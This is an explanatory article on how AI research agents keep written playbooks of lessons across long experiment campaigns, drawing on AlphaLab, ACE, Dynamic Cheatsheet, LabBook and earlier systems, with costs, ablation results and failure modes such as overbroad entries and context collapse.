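# Playbooks as memory for AI agents in long research campaigns

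## What a research playbook is and why agents need one

A research playbook is a text document in which AI agents record what they learn from their experiments. They reread it before choosing and building the next ones. The agents are language models that can run commands and edit files. Someone gives them a measurable objective, such as increasing a program's speed or reducing a forecast's error, and they try one change after another for hours or days with little or no human help.

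Agents need a playbook because of two facts about language models. First, training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and using the model afterwards doesn't change them. An agent that sees a training run crash has the same weights as before. Second, in each call the model works only from the text supplied, up to a limit called the **context window**. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that a deployed model therefore approaches every problem afresh and tends to rediscover the same insights and repeat the same mistakes. The lessons of an experiment are lost unless an agent writes them down and a later prompt includes them.

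### One campaign and the words for its parts

Suppose a laboratory wants the best small language model it can train in twenty minutes on a single graphics processor, and gives a system of agents 50 attempts. This example closely follows a problem that Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their automated research system at Morgan Stanley in *AlphaLab*, and much of the vocabulary here comes from that paper.

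All 50 attempts at the objective together make up a **campaign**. Each attempt is an **experiment**, in which the agents build, run and score one configuration or program. Experiment 7 might be a ten-layer network with an unusual learning-rate schedule. Its score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, so lower is better. The **evaluation harness** is the code that runs and scores every experiment. It has to stay the same for all 50, because otherwise a better score might only mean an easier test.

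Two kinds of agent divide the work. The **Strategist** reads the results so far and decides which experiments to run next. A **Worker** receives a single task, which may be to write the code for an experiment, fix it after a crash, or analyse the results. The Worker writes its analysis as a **debrief**, a short account of one finished experiment that gives the score, anything odd in the training curve, and a guess at the cause. The code, scores and raw output go into the **experimental log** unsummarised.

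Suppose that several early experiments lose much of their twenty minutes to torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that translates the model into faster code at the start of a run. The Strategist opens the **playbook** and adds a line: "Disable torch.compile: compilation overhead is significant under a 20-min budget." Such a line is called an **entry**, though other papers use the terms lesson, insight or card. This entry is real; GPT-5.2 wrote it during an AlphaLab campaign. Later prompts include the playbook, so the Worker that builds experiment 8 turns the feature off immediately. An agent on a **fresh start**, a run that begins with no information from earlier experiments or tasks, would have to lose the same minutes again to learn this. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call such runs stateless in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*.

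Shortening the same entry to "disable torch.compile", as Hogan and colleagues do when they mention it in passing, is enough to make it a **false entry**. The term covers entries that are wrong and entries that claim more than their evidence supports. Nobody in that campaign trained a model for three days. In a run that long, a few minutes of compilation would hardly matter, and the faster code would probably save many times that. An overbroad entry is harder to catch than a plain error because it comes from a real experiment, which anyone who checks will find in the log.

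To test whether the playbook was worth having, the laboratory can run an **ablation**, which means repeating the 50-experiment campaign without the playbook while keeping the model, the harness and everything else the same. AlphaLab campaigns took about 40 hours and $150 to $200 in model calls, not counting the cost of processors, and Hogan and colleagues call exhaustive ablation prohibitive at that price.

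### Four ways to carry experience forward

A playbook is only one place to store the lessons of the first seven experiments. The most obvious alternative is to keep the full transcript in the prompt, including every command, error message and remark, and let the model find what it needs. Nobody then has to judge what matters, so nothing is lost through bad judgement. The problem is the transcript's length. A representative 50-experiment campaign in AlphaLab, run with GPT-5.2 on the language-model problem, made 2,892 calls to the model, and the transcript would have to include them all. Suzgun and colleagues tested a version of their system that appended the entire history to each prompt, but only on two mathematics exams of 30 questions each, which were short enough to allow it.

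Dividing the work among several agents relieves the pressure on each context window, but *Build Your Personalized Research Group* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agents must then pass findings to each other in messages, and details get distorted with each retelling. The paper's framework gives the agents a shared folder, so that a message can refer to the original file instead of paraphrasing it. The framework also shortens an agent's history automatically when it grows too long. Many long-running agents depend on this kind of compaction, so under the first option the transcript is already a summary, and usually one that nobody has read.

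An experimental log keeps just as much, but on disk. For example, Willison (2026) mentions a plugin called pi-autoresearch that stores the state of its experiments in a single file, autoresearch.jsonl. A log can grow without crowding the prompt, and it is the only one of the four that can settle a dispute about what happened in experiment 7. But it has no effect until an agent opens it, and it records results, while an agent needs conclusions to decide what to do next. Fifty scores and fifty scripts do not contain the sentence about torch.compile, so each new agent that has only the log must work it out again.

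The playbook stores conclusions without the evidence for them. It is short enough to go into every prompt, so each agent starts with what the others found, and a person can quickly read it and delete a line. But some agent decided that each finding was real and worth including, and chose how to word it. A later reader can't judge those decisions from the playbook alone, so a sensible campaign also keeps the log.

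The remaining option is to retrain the model's weights on the results. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes this as internal memory, and text records such as logs and playbooks as external memory. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the context window, and the agent doesn't have to remember to look it up. But *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) observes that such training is expensive, that it can make a model worse at other things, and that companies offer the strongest models only as a service, without releasing the weights. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can inspect text, that new knowledge can be added to it while the system is running, and that a different model can use it unchanged.

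Fifty experiments provide very little training data. A playbook is also easier to correct: if the lesson about torch.compile turns out to be too broad, an editor can fix it in seconds, whereas nobody can find that lesson in a model's weights.

### From Reflexion to the playbook

The practice of giving a model written lessons instead of training it on them took its present form in 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language model reviewed each failed attempt at a task and wrote a note on what had gone wrong, which was added to the prompt for the next attempt. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato, a GPT-3 agent with these notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. Without them, it stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. Written reflections also helped when the agent could already see the full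 transcript of its latest attempt, improving results by a further 8 percentage points on questions that required reasoning over several documents. But each note was used only for the task that had produced it, and the context windows of the time limited the memory to between one and three notes.

Two months later, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that kept what it learned from task to task. The agent used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs, and stored each successful program in a library under a description of what it did. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs and built on them. In a new world, with an empty inventory and four tasks it had never seen, the agent completed all four in each of three trials. It made a diamond pickaxe in an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it needed 36 and succeeded in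 only two of three trials. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which solved none of the four tasks by itself but solved three of them at least once with it.

Hogan and colleagues regard Voyager as the system most similar to their playbook, but Voyager's entries were easier to check. Voyager added a program to its library only after the program had run in the game and a second instance of GPT-4 had judged the task complete. A faulty program that got through would fail visibly the next time it ran. By contrast, a playbook entry such as "wider networks do better at this size" is a claim about the world, and no error message appears when it is false.

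ExpeL, from August 2023, brought the memory closer to a list of findings. Zhao and colleagues let an agent practise on a set of training tasks, then gave GPT-4 pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, along with groups of successes from different tasks, and asked it to maintain a list of general insights. GPT-4 could add an insight, edit one, vote one up or vote one down. Each new insight started with a count of two. Upvotes and edits raised the count, downvotes lowered it, and the insight was removed if the count reached zero. This helped guard against false entries, since even a successful attempt can be clumsy and lead to a wrong insight. During testing, the agent had the whole list in its prompt and one try at each task.

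ExpeL's prompt included an instruction not to mention the trials in the rules, so that the rules would apply generally. That is reasonable enough for household chores, but copying the instruction in a research campaign would remove the words "under a 20-min budget", which keep the entry about torch.compile true.

By 2025 the list had become a document that the model revises as it works. This approach appears in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* and later in *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), where Zhang and colleagues use the term "evolving playbooks".

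### Autoresearch, the simplest automated campaign

In the spring of 2026, the best-known program for running automated research campaigns was *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, released it that March. It needs only one agent and one graphics processor, and it has three main files. The file prepare.py contains the data preparation and the scoring, and nobody changes it during a campaign. The agent edits train.py, which holds the model and the training procedure. The human edits program.md, a page of plain instructions to the agent.

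In each round of the loop, the agent changes train.py, trains for exactly five minutes, and checks the score in bits per byte. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and begins again. That makes about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The fixed training time makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, but results from one machine do not carry over to another, and neither does any finding an agent might write down.

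*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which by Karpathy's figure together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the program overnight on company data and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Some critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated search over model designs that large laboratories had practised for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker than his, in which a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments.

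How it learns from them is less clear than the answer suggests. Each accepted change stays in train.py and becomes the starting point for the next, but a discarded change leaves no trace in the code. If 20 experiments in 700 brought an improvement, the other 680 survive only in the log and in whatever part of the session still fits in the context window. An agent that can no longer see them may repeat failed experiments. A playbook is good at keeping these results. Program.md could hold them too, but in the basic version the human writes that file. A playbook is roughly what it becomes once the agents may also write in it. The case for a playbook is stronger in the future Karpathy describes, where many agents explore in parallel like a research community, because separate agents share no session.

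It is harder to say whether a playbook would have improved those two days. That depends partly on when a written memory beats a fresh start. Entries take up space and attention, and a capable model may rediscover in ten minutes what is in the playbook. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2026, Qin and colleagues tested five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. All five reached good solutions sooner on average when they kept their experience from earlier tasks, but their final solutions were not reliably better.

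A mistaken conclusion in a playbook goes into every later prompt, whereas with a fresh start it would disappear with the run that produced it. It may also shape the choice of experiments so that none of them can expose it. For example, a Strategist that has read "disable torch.compile" has no reason to schedule the run that would show the feature helping.

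## Running the loop from experiment to playbook and back

AlphaLab, the Morgan Stanley system behind the torch.compile example, is a good case to study because Hogan and colleagues published its scores, its schedule, some of its prompts and long excerpts from its playbooks. They ran it mainly on three problems: training language models of under 100 million parameters in twenty minutes, writing CUDA kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on an Nvidia graphics processor), and forecasting how full the road would be at 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area over the next 24 hours. The results below come from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as they stood in February and March 2026, and newer models have since replaced both.

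### Before the first experiment

The user supplies a dataset and an objective in plain language. An agent then writes or adapts eleven files that fit the system to the problem. Nine are prompts for the agent roles and one defines the metric. The last, domain_knowledge.md, goes into every agent's context for the whole campaign, so the agents share a document even while the playbook is still empty. For the language-model problem, this file contained the formula for bits per byte, a description of the mix of languages in the data, and a suggestion to use networks of 6 to 12 layers.

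Next an Explorer agent draws up a checklist and works through it, running scripts, making plots and searching the web for earlier work. It saves its findings as notes, which the Strategist reads at every later turn. On the language-model problem, GPT-5.2 noted that putting the question before each answer in the training text improved the score after 90 seconds from about 3.00 to 2.46 bits per byte. On the traffic problem, it noted that traffic at a given hour is more like traffic at that hour a week earlier than a day earlier, so a model needs more than 192 hours of history.

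Exploration takes 30 to 90 minutes according to the paper's appendix, two to three hours according to the project's web page by Hogan and colleagues, and three to four hours according to a 2026 conference talk about the system. It seems to be worthwhile. When Hogan and colleagues skipped it, the score of the best language model GPT-5.2 produced worsened from 0.970 to 1.091. This compares only two single runs, but the gap of 0.121 is about twice the spread among five repeats of the full system.

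A Builder agent then writes the evaluation harness, and a Critic that hasn't seen the Builder's reasoning checks the code for mistakes such as test data leaking into training. Once the Critic approves the code, a Tester writes and runs automated tests. In the traffic campaign, the Critic found two faults. When little history was available, the input window could overlap the hours the model had to predict, and one error measure assumed a weekly cycle instead of the daily cycle used in the standard benchmark. The Builder fixed both, all 23 tests passed, and the whole phase took about 40 minutes. The system limits the number of review rounds because a model instructed to find problems keeps finding them.

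This care comes before any experiment because the later loop cannot detect a bad metric. It would optimise the wrong thing and report the results as findings, and some faulty scores did get past the Critic. The harness also needs protection after it is finished. Late in GPT-5.2's language-model campaign, a Worker repairing something else left an indentation error in the harness, and every experiment after that failed at launch. A copy of this design would be safer if Workers had read-only access to the harness files.

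### From a proposal to a debrief

The Dispatcher, an ordinary Python program that makes no model calls itself, runs the experimental phase. About every 30 seconds, it checks which jobs have finished and gives free Workers their next tasks. It assigns repairs first, then analysis, then new code. Repairs keep processor time already used from going to waste, and the Strategist can't learn from a result until it has been written up.

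To build a new experiment, a Worker reads the Strategist's specification, the playbook, and the harness code, then typically writes 200 to 400 lines of code. Before the experiment joins the queue for a processor, the Worker tries the code on a tiny sample (for traffic, ten forecasts in under a minute) and then checks it against real data. If the full run crashes, a Worker gets the error log and tries to repair the code. After two failed repairs, the system abandons the experiment.

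When a run succeeds, a Worker extracts the scores and writes the debrief. In the debrief for Opus 4.6's best language model, the Worker reported 0.7578 bits per byte, 0.6% better than the previous best. It attributed the gain to cutting the model from 12 layers to 10, which made each training step about 3% faster, and suggested larger batches because the run had used only 27 of the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. A Strategist needs this kind of information, but only the score and memory use are measurements. The Worker's explanation for the improvement is a guess, and the improvement itself may not be real. It is less than 0.005 bits per byte, and Hogan and colleagues put the noise from jobs competing for the processors at around 0.05.

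Workers don't communicate directly. They send their debriefs to the Strategist, and a finding reaches other Workers only if the Strategist puts it in the playbook. This keeps each Worker's prompt short and lets one agent compare the findings before anyone acts on them, but it also delays their spread. Suppose the Worker on experiment 11 discovers that a library function has been renamed. If the Strategist next revises the playbook after experiment 15, the Workers on experiments 12 to 15 may all run into the same problem. If the Strategist decides the change is too trivial to record, later Workers may run into it too. The one way around this is a Supervisor agent, which can add warnings to domain_knowledge.md when too many experiments fail.

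### What the Strategist reads and decides

The Dispatcher calls the Strategist after every five analysed experiments. Its prompt contains:

- the leaderboard, which ranks the experiments so far by score
- the recent debriefs
- the full playbook
- the Explorer's notes
- the number of experiments left in the budget

The Strategist returns specifications for new experiments, a list of queued experiments to cancel, and an updated playbook. Cancelling matters because the queue holds ideas from earlier turns, which were based on fewer results. In its language-model campaign, Opus 4.6 cancelled 14 of 50 experiments and the Workers analysed the other 36. With one Strategist call per five analyses, that is about seven turns. A forty-hour campaign can therefore depend on about seven decisions, each starting from what the playbook contained at the time.

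The Strategist's instructions change as the budget runs down:

| Experiments left | Instruction to the Strategist |
|---|---|
| More than 20 | Explore freely, with varied architectures, features and settings |
| 10 to 20 | Concentrate on the directions that look promising |
| 5 to 10 | Propose only refinements of the top performers that are very likely to work |
| Fewer than 5 | Propose an experiment only on strong evidence that it will beat the best so far |
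| 0 | Stop, summarise the findings and recommend next steps |

With a budget of 50 experiments, the agent explores freely for the first 30. In all three problems, scores improved quickly over the first 10 to 15 experiments, and by experiment 25 to 30 the best score was usually within 5% of its final value. The later instructions therefore mostly guide small refinements.

The instruction to "explore freely" allows a Strategist to explore but doesn't make it do so. In its traffic campaign, Opus 4.6 had settled on a single forecasting architecture by about experiment 10, with 40 still to go. AlphaLab also stops a campaign after 20 experiments in a row without improvement, but these campaigns always ran out of budget first.

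### The traffic campaign after fifteen experiments

Hogan and colleagues describe one Strategist turn in detail, the third in GPT-5.2's traffic campaign. That campaign's score is root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of a forecasting mistake, so lower is better. A forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier scores 0.0287.

A network called TSMixer led the leaderboard with a score of 0.0230. One recent debrief recorded a temporal convolutional network (TCN) as a failure, with a score of 0.050. Another recorded 0.0226 for an iTransformer, a network that treats each sensor as a unit and learns how the sensors relate. That score should have put the iTransformer first, and the paper doesn't explain why TSMixer still led. Perhaps the leaderboard lagged slightly behind the debriefs.

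The Strategist proposed three experiments: an iTransformer that also receives the hour of the week; ridge stacking, which combines the forecasts of several models with a simple regression; and per-horizon calibration, which applies a separate correction to each of the 24 hours ahead. It also cancelled four queued experiments, including more TCNs and some slow versions of the N-HiTS network. Then it added an entry to the playbook: "iTransformer + calendar features is the strongest family; TCN is not competitive."

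The results supported the part about the iTransformer. The campaign's four best results all came from iTransformers with calendar features, and the best of them was 0.02204. Ridge stacking did worse, at 0.0234. Some versions of N-HiTS were cancelled, but another finished fifth.

The claim about TCNs has weaker support. Predicting that the road will stay exactly as full as it is now gives an error of 0.0446, and the TCN did worse. A trained network that does worse than copying the last value is more likely to have a bug than to be the wrong kind of network. The cancellations may still have been sensible, because the iTransformer was already far ahead and experiments were scarce. But an entry reading "the one TCN debrief reports 0.050, possibly a bug" would have justified them just as well and left a later Strategist free to try TCNs again, whereas the current entry steers every later Worker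 and Strategist away from the whole family.

### What the playbooks came to contain

Many entries are positive findings. In the kernel campaign, GPT-5.2 discovered that it could multiply by a diagonal matrix by scaling each row of the other matrix by one number, and the playbook records speedups of 10 to 68 times from doing this instead of a full matrix multiplication. Another entry reads "Warp-shuffle reductions yield 73–75× on sum operations", which refers to a way for groups of threads to add up numbers without going through shared memory. These entries are useful because they include the operation, the technique and the size of the gain, so a Worker can tell whether its own task is similar.

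Besides techniques, the same playbook lists things not to attempt. The clearest example is convolution, where handwritten kernels ran at 0.05 to 0.73 times the speed of the existing code because Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, is so well tuned. Hogan and colleagues consider such entries as valuable as the positive ones. A failed kernel leaves nothing for a later Worker to build on, so without the warning someone is likely to try it again. Another entry forbids kernels that depend on CUTLASS, a library of templates for matrix operations, because the copy on that machine was incomplete. If somebody finishes installing the library, the entry will be wrong, and an agent that obeys it will not discover the change.

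Warnings about infrastructure take up a good deal of space in GPT-5.2's playbooks. Its language-model campaign produced another warning about torch.compile, this time about crashes rather than compilation time. The feature had crashed repeatedly because of how the model's code stored position information, leaving five experiments without a valid score. The advice is more careful than before: "Treat compile as opt-in only with cache pre-init and cudagraphs disabled." This tells a Worker when the feature might be safe to use, whereas a warning about compilation time alone would lead the Worker to turn it off without learning about the bug.

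Some entries are instructions for the Strategist itself. One rule in the kernel playbook is that if a technique has "failed on 2+ similar tasks, cancel all remaining variants". GPT-5.2 applied it to convolutions after two slow kernels and cleared the rest from the queue. Two failures are thin evidence, but the quality of cuDNN was a good reason to expect more. The rule doesn't require such a reason, though, so it would also cancel a promising technique after two Workers had made the same mistake in their code.

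The playbook can also fall behind the results. After 50 experiments, GPT-5.2's language-model playbook still listed experiment 14, a 24-layer network with a score of 0.9786, as the verified best, although the campaign's actual best was an 8-layer network at 0.9697. The Strategist had found that scores from quick trial runs were being mixed with full ones on the leaderboard, so it may have doubted the newer result. A Worker that took its starting point from the playbook would still have started from the wrong network. It is safer to have a program fill in the best score from the log.

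### How the playbooks grew and differed

A playbook grows fastest over the first 15 or so experiments, when almost every result is new. After that, the Strategist spends more effort merging and correcting entries. In its early entries on the language-model problem, Opus 4.6 recommended deep networks of 20 layers. Such networks did badly in experiments 15 to 20, so the Strategist replaced the advice with a warning that 14 layers or more was too deep for twenty minutes of training.

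By the end, GPT-5.2's traffic playbook was about 800 words long and its language-model playbook about 2,000. Opus 4.6's language-model playbook was about 2,500 words long, in seven parts that included definitive findings, confirmed losers and lessons for future work. A person can read any of these in about ten minutes.

Opus 4.6 tends to rank and compare in its playbooks. Its traffic playbook, for example, sorts methods into tiers from S down to C. GPT-5.2's playbooks are more like to-do lists, with experiments to rerun, faults to fix and checks to make before trusting a score. It is uncertain how much of this difference comes from the models themselves, because Hogan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort in most campaigns and it also had far more crashes to deal with. On the language-model problem, 38% of its experiments gave no valid score, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

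In the traffic campaigns, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also reached different conclusions about post-processing corrections, and both may be right because they were correcting different models. GPT-5.2 called per-horizon calibration "the single most impactful post-processing step" for its iTransformer. Opus 4.6 spent 14 experiments on similar corrections to a temporal fusion transformer (TFT) and concluded that all of them had failed. It judged the TFT's remaining errors to be almost random.

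The disagreement over depth is similar. GPT-5.2 got its second-best language model from 24 layers, well past the point that Opus 4.6 called too deep, but the two campaigns used different tokenizers, which split text into units for the model. Anyone merging two playbooks should make sure that each entry names the setup it came from. Otherwise the merged playbook will contain instructions for a Worker both to calibrate and to skip calibration.

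### What a campaign costs and what it achieved

The 50-experiment campaigns took between 12 and 48 hours on four H100 processors. Model calls cost $150 to $200 per campaign, or $3 to $4 per experiment, and renting the processors would add roughly $100 to $600 per campaign. The experimental phase accounts for almost all the model cost because it uses 97 to 98% of the tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. Later experiments cost more because the Strategist's prompt keeps growing.

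The playbook adds little to the cost of a campaign. GPT-5.2's language-model campaign used 84.3 million input tokens, or about 29,000 per call. A playbook at its full length of 2,000 words would be fewer than 3,000 tokens, about a tenth of an average prompt. To reduce costs, it makes sense to look at the debriefs, code and logs that agents read before cutting playbook entries.

For comparison, Hogan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with a single call per problem, plus one retry, and in a 50-round loop modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch.

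| Problem and measure | Single call, GPT-5.2 | Simple loop, GPT-5.2 | AlphaLab, GPT-5.2 | AlphaLab, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.248 | 1.020 | 0.970 | 0.758 |
| Traffic, forecast error (lower is better) | 0.0269 | 0.0278 | 0.0220 | 0.0214 |
| Kernels, mean speed relative to torch.compile (higher is better) | – | – | 4.4× | 4.0× |

The traffic results are 23% and 25% better than repeating last week's values. In the kernel campaigns, most kernels ran between one and five times as fast as the compiled code, but a few much larger speedups, up to 91 times, raise the averages. The averages also leave out kernels that produced wrong results.

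AlphaLab beat the simple loop on both problems where the two were compared, but spent about three times as much on model calls. The simple loop lacks AlphaLab's playbook, exploration phase, separate roles and parallel experiments, so we can't tell from the table which of them made the difference. On the language-model problem, replacing GPT-5.2 with Opus 4.6 improved the score by 0.212, over four times as much as replacing the simple loop with AlphaLab did.

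### How far "online prompt optimization" fits

Hogan and colleagues describe the playbook as "a form of online prompt optimization". The weights stay fixed, so the agents can work differently at experiment 40 than at experiment 4 only if their prompts have changed. The playbook is the part of the prompt that changes in response to results. The optimization is "online" because it happens during the campaign rather than in a training stage beforehand.

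An entry about memory limits written after experiment 5 does change the instructions for experiment 6, without a human editing them. Hogan and colleagues add that by the end a playbook contains methods that were not in the system's prompts or code at launch. This is surely true of the warp-shuffle numbers. It is less clear for one of the best-known findings, Opus 4.6's preference for networks of 10 to 12 layers and a width of 672 to 752. The published excerpt from domain_knowledge.md, which an agent wrote before any experiment, already recommends 6 to 12 layers and a width of 512 to 768. If Opus 4.6 had the same advice in its prompt, its experiments narrowed a range it had been given.

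"Optimization" fits less well than the rest of the phrase. Optimising a prompt normally means trying different versions on the same tasks and keeping whichever scores best, as the simple loop does with code. AlphaLab scores its experiments, but it never checks whether Workers do better with a playbook entry than without it. The Strategist adds entries on its own judgment, and if five experiments go badly after an update, the system doesn't restore the earlier version. The Strategist might attribute the failures to the new entry, or it might attribute them to the experiments and write another entry about them.

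A rising leaderboard doesn't show that the playbook is improving either, because the best of 50 attempts can't be worse than the best of the first 25, even if the playbook's advice is wrong. In the one campaign that Hogan and colleagues ran with the playbook disabled, the final score was 2.5% worse, which is within the spread of repeated runs of the full system.

In effect, one agent keeps rewriting the other agents' instructions based on their reports. This can work very well, but it depends on that agent's judgement in a way that optimisation does not.

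The team has since moved towards measuring the system itself. In the 2026 conference talk, Brendan Rappazzo of Morgan Stanley conceded that having a Strategist direct a group of Workers sounds plausible but isn't necessarily the best arrangement. For AlphaLab 2.0, the team has built about ten to twenty fixed test problems. On each, the system submits models and sees a public score, while the user keeps a private one. A language model can then change the harness that runs the agents, for instance by adding a second Strategist, and check whether the results improve. The same setup could compare two ways of keeping a playbook, which would fully justify the term "optimization".

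## Choosing how to write and store findings

Before a campaign starts, someone has to decide what form its memory will take. An instruction such as "update the playbook after each batch" determines most of the choices without stating them, so it helps to list them.

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the document or append entries | It stays short, and new advice replaces old | No finding disappears by accident |
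| Keep only a summary or also an exact log | Agents have less to search | Agents can recover old code and check claims |
| Free text or a fixed schema | An entry can explain a cause or a condition | Programs can sort, count and check entries |
| One shared store or one per agent | Every agent can use every finding | A mistake misleads only one agent |

In AlphaLab, the Strategist returns a revised free-text playbook at each turn, all the agents read the same copy, and the log stays on disk. Other teams made different choices, and a few measured the effects.

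### Whole rewrites and context collapse

Dynamic Cheatsheet, from April 2025, has a model rewrite its entire memory after every problem. Two roles take turns, and the same model can play both with different prompts. A generator answers problem *x*ᵢ using the current memory *M*ᵢ, and a curator then writes the next version of the memory:

*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Later steps can't recover anything the curator leaves out of *M*ᵢ₊₁, because each step receives only the latest version. Suzgun and colleagues instruct the curator to keep what could help with other problems, correct or remove what is wrong, and keep the memory compact. The curator gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, so it has to assess that too. A second version of the system retrieves the three most similar earlier problems, along with the model's answers to them, and updates the memory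 before answering instead of afterwards.

This works very well when a single discovery solves every task. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with fuller instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with the second version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. Early in the sequence, it wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, and it reused that program from then on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stored a general method and improved only from 12% to 14%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also gained little on the harder tasks, because it found few correct solutions and filled its memory with flawed ones. Newer models have since replaced all three.

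Rewriting the whole memory is risky when it holds many separate findings, as a research campaign usually requires. Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the curator cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. They use the term **context collapse** for cases where a model that has to rewrite a long document in full suddenly produces a much shorter and less informative one.

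Without any memory, the agent's accuracy was 63.7%. The long memory had raised it by 3 points, but the collapse then lowered it by nearly 10, leaving the agent less accurate than it was with no memory. This is a single case, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how often it happens. Across all of AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet still raised the DeepSeek-V3.1 agent's average accuracy from 42.4% to 51.9%. But a Strategist that received a collapsed playbook would have no sign that anything was missing. A simple precaution is to have a program save every version and reject any rewrite that cuts the document by more than, say, half.

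A playbook can also lose detail gradually. Zhang and colleagues use the term **brevity bias** for the tendency of automatic prompt-improving methods to drift towards short, generic instructions. They cite work on writing software tests, in which repeated optimisation kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", advice that is unobjectionable but too generic to learn from. In a research playbook, the easiest words to cut are the conditions on a finding, such as the time limit in the torch.compile entry.

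### Itemised updates in ACE

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE so that no model ever rewrites the whole playbook. The playbook is a list of bullets. Each has an identifier, two counters for how often agents found it helpful or harmful, and a short text such as a strategy or a common mistake. An update has four steps:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and flags the bullets that helped or misled it.
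2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons, which it can refine over several rounds.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or changed bullets.
4. An ordinary program merges the bullets into the playbook. It appends the new ones, updates existing ones in place, and removes near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

Bullets that an update doesn't concern keep their exact wording. A poorly written update at step 61 can therefore add a bad bullet or spoil an existing one, but it can't erase the previous sixty steps of work.

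Reflection and curation are separate because the Reflector has to work out why an attempt failed, while the Curator has to take into account what the playbook already contains. AlphaLab has a similar division, in which Workers write debriefs and the Strategist decides what to keep.

Most of ACE's advantage seems to come from the itemised updates. In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues built playbooks from training tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested them on AppWorld's normal-difficulty tasks. The agent averaged 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 when ACE rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3 when ACE made itemised updates. On the same tasks, a separate Reflector added only about 3 points.

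The headline comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet slightly overstates ACE's advantage. When both systems learned during the test, ACE averaged 59.5% on AppWorld and Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9%, but ACE had already built a playbook from training tasks. When ACE started with an empty playbook, it averaged 56.1%, which reduces its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

Itemised updates are also faster and cheaper to write, since the Curator produces a few lines instead of a whole document. Learning to label financial terms took an hour and a half and cost $2.90 with ACE, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. The resulting playbooks are long, and on AppWorld they more than doubled the input for each task. But in a test with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's system had already processed and cached 92% of that input, which cut the input bill by 83%.

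This approach preserves bad entries as well as good ones. AlphaLab's Strategist could drop its early advice to build 20-layer networks when it next revised the playbook. In ACE, a bad bullet stays until someone notices and changes it. The counters help, but they record agents' opinions of a bullet, not its measured effect. On the financial labelling task, with no correct answers to learn from, ACE scored 67.3% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 68.3%, both below the 70.7% the model scored without memory. Zhang and colleagues also concede that some tasks do better with a few short instructions, so even if the playbook preserves every detail, not every agent necessarily needs to read it all.

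### LabBook's short note and exact log

*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) has a single agent rewrite a short note in full at every step, but also keeps each program and its result in an append-only log, which the system adds to without changing earlier records. If a rewrite drops a detail, the agent can still look it up in the log.

Each iteration runs one experiment:

1. The harness puts together a prompt with the task, the note, the latest program and its full result, the best score so far, and the iteration that first reached it.
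2. The agent can read from the log up to five times. HISTORY returns a list of iterations with their scores, CODE(i) returns the complete program from iteration i, and RESULT(i) returns the evaluator's full feedback on that program. DONE ends the reading early.
3. In one output, the agent writes the next program and a new version of the note.
4. The harness runs the program and adds the program and its result to the log.

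The harness calculates the best score, so the agent always has the right figure even if the note is out of date. Because the agent writes the note together with the new program, it doesn't yet know how the program will score and can describe it only as an attempt. The score arrives in the next prompt.

The note is free text, but the instructions specify what it should cover. For each approach, the agent records the idea, the best score, the decisive details and the main lesson, and marks the approach as promising, partial or ruled out. After 50 iterations, the notes were 1.4 to 4.9 kilobytes long, or very roughly 200 to 800 words, while the logs behind them were 461 to 1,450 kilobytes.

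Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They ran each version for 30 iterations on nine tasks in mathematics, computer systems and scheduling, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. They divided each score by the best score any version achieved on that task, then averaged the results across tasks, so a version that was best on every task would get 1.

| Version | Average score | Average cost per task |
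|---|---|---|
| Full LabBook | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Log but no lasting note | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Entire history in every prompt | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Note, with only the best program supplied from the log | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Note but no access to the log | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| Independent attempts with no memory | 0.873 | $0.118 |

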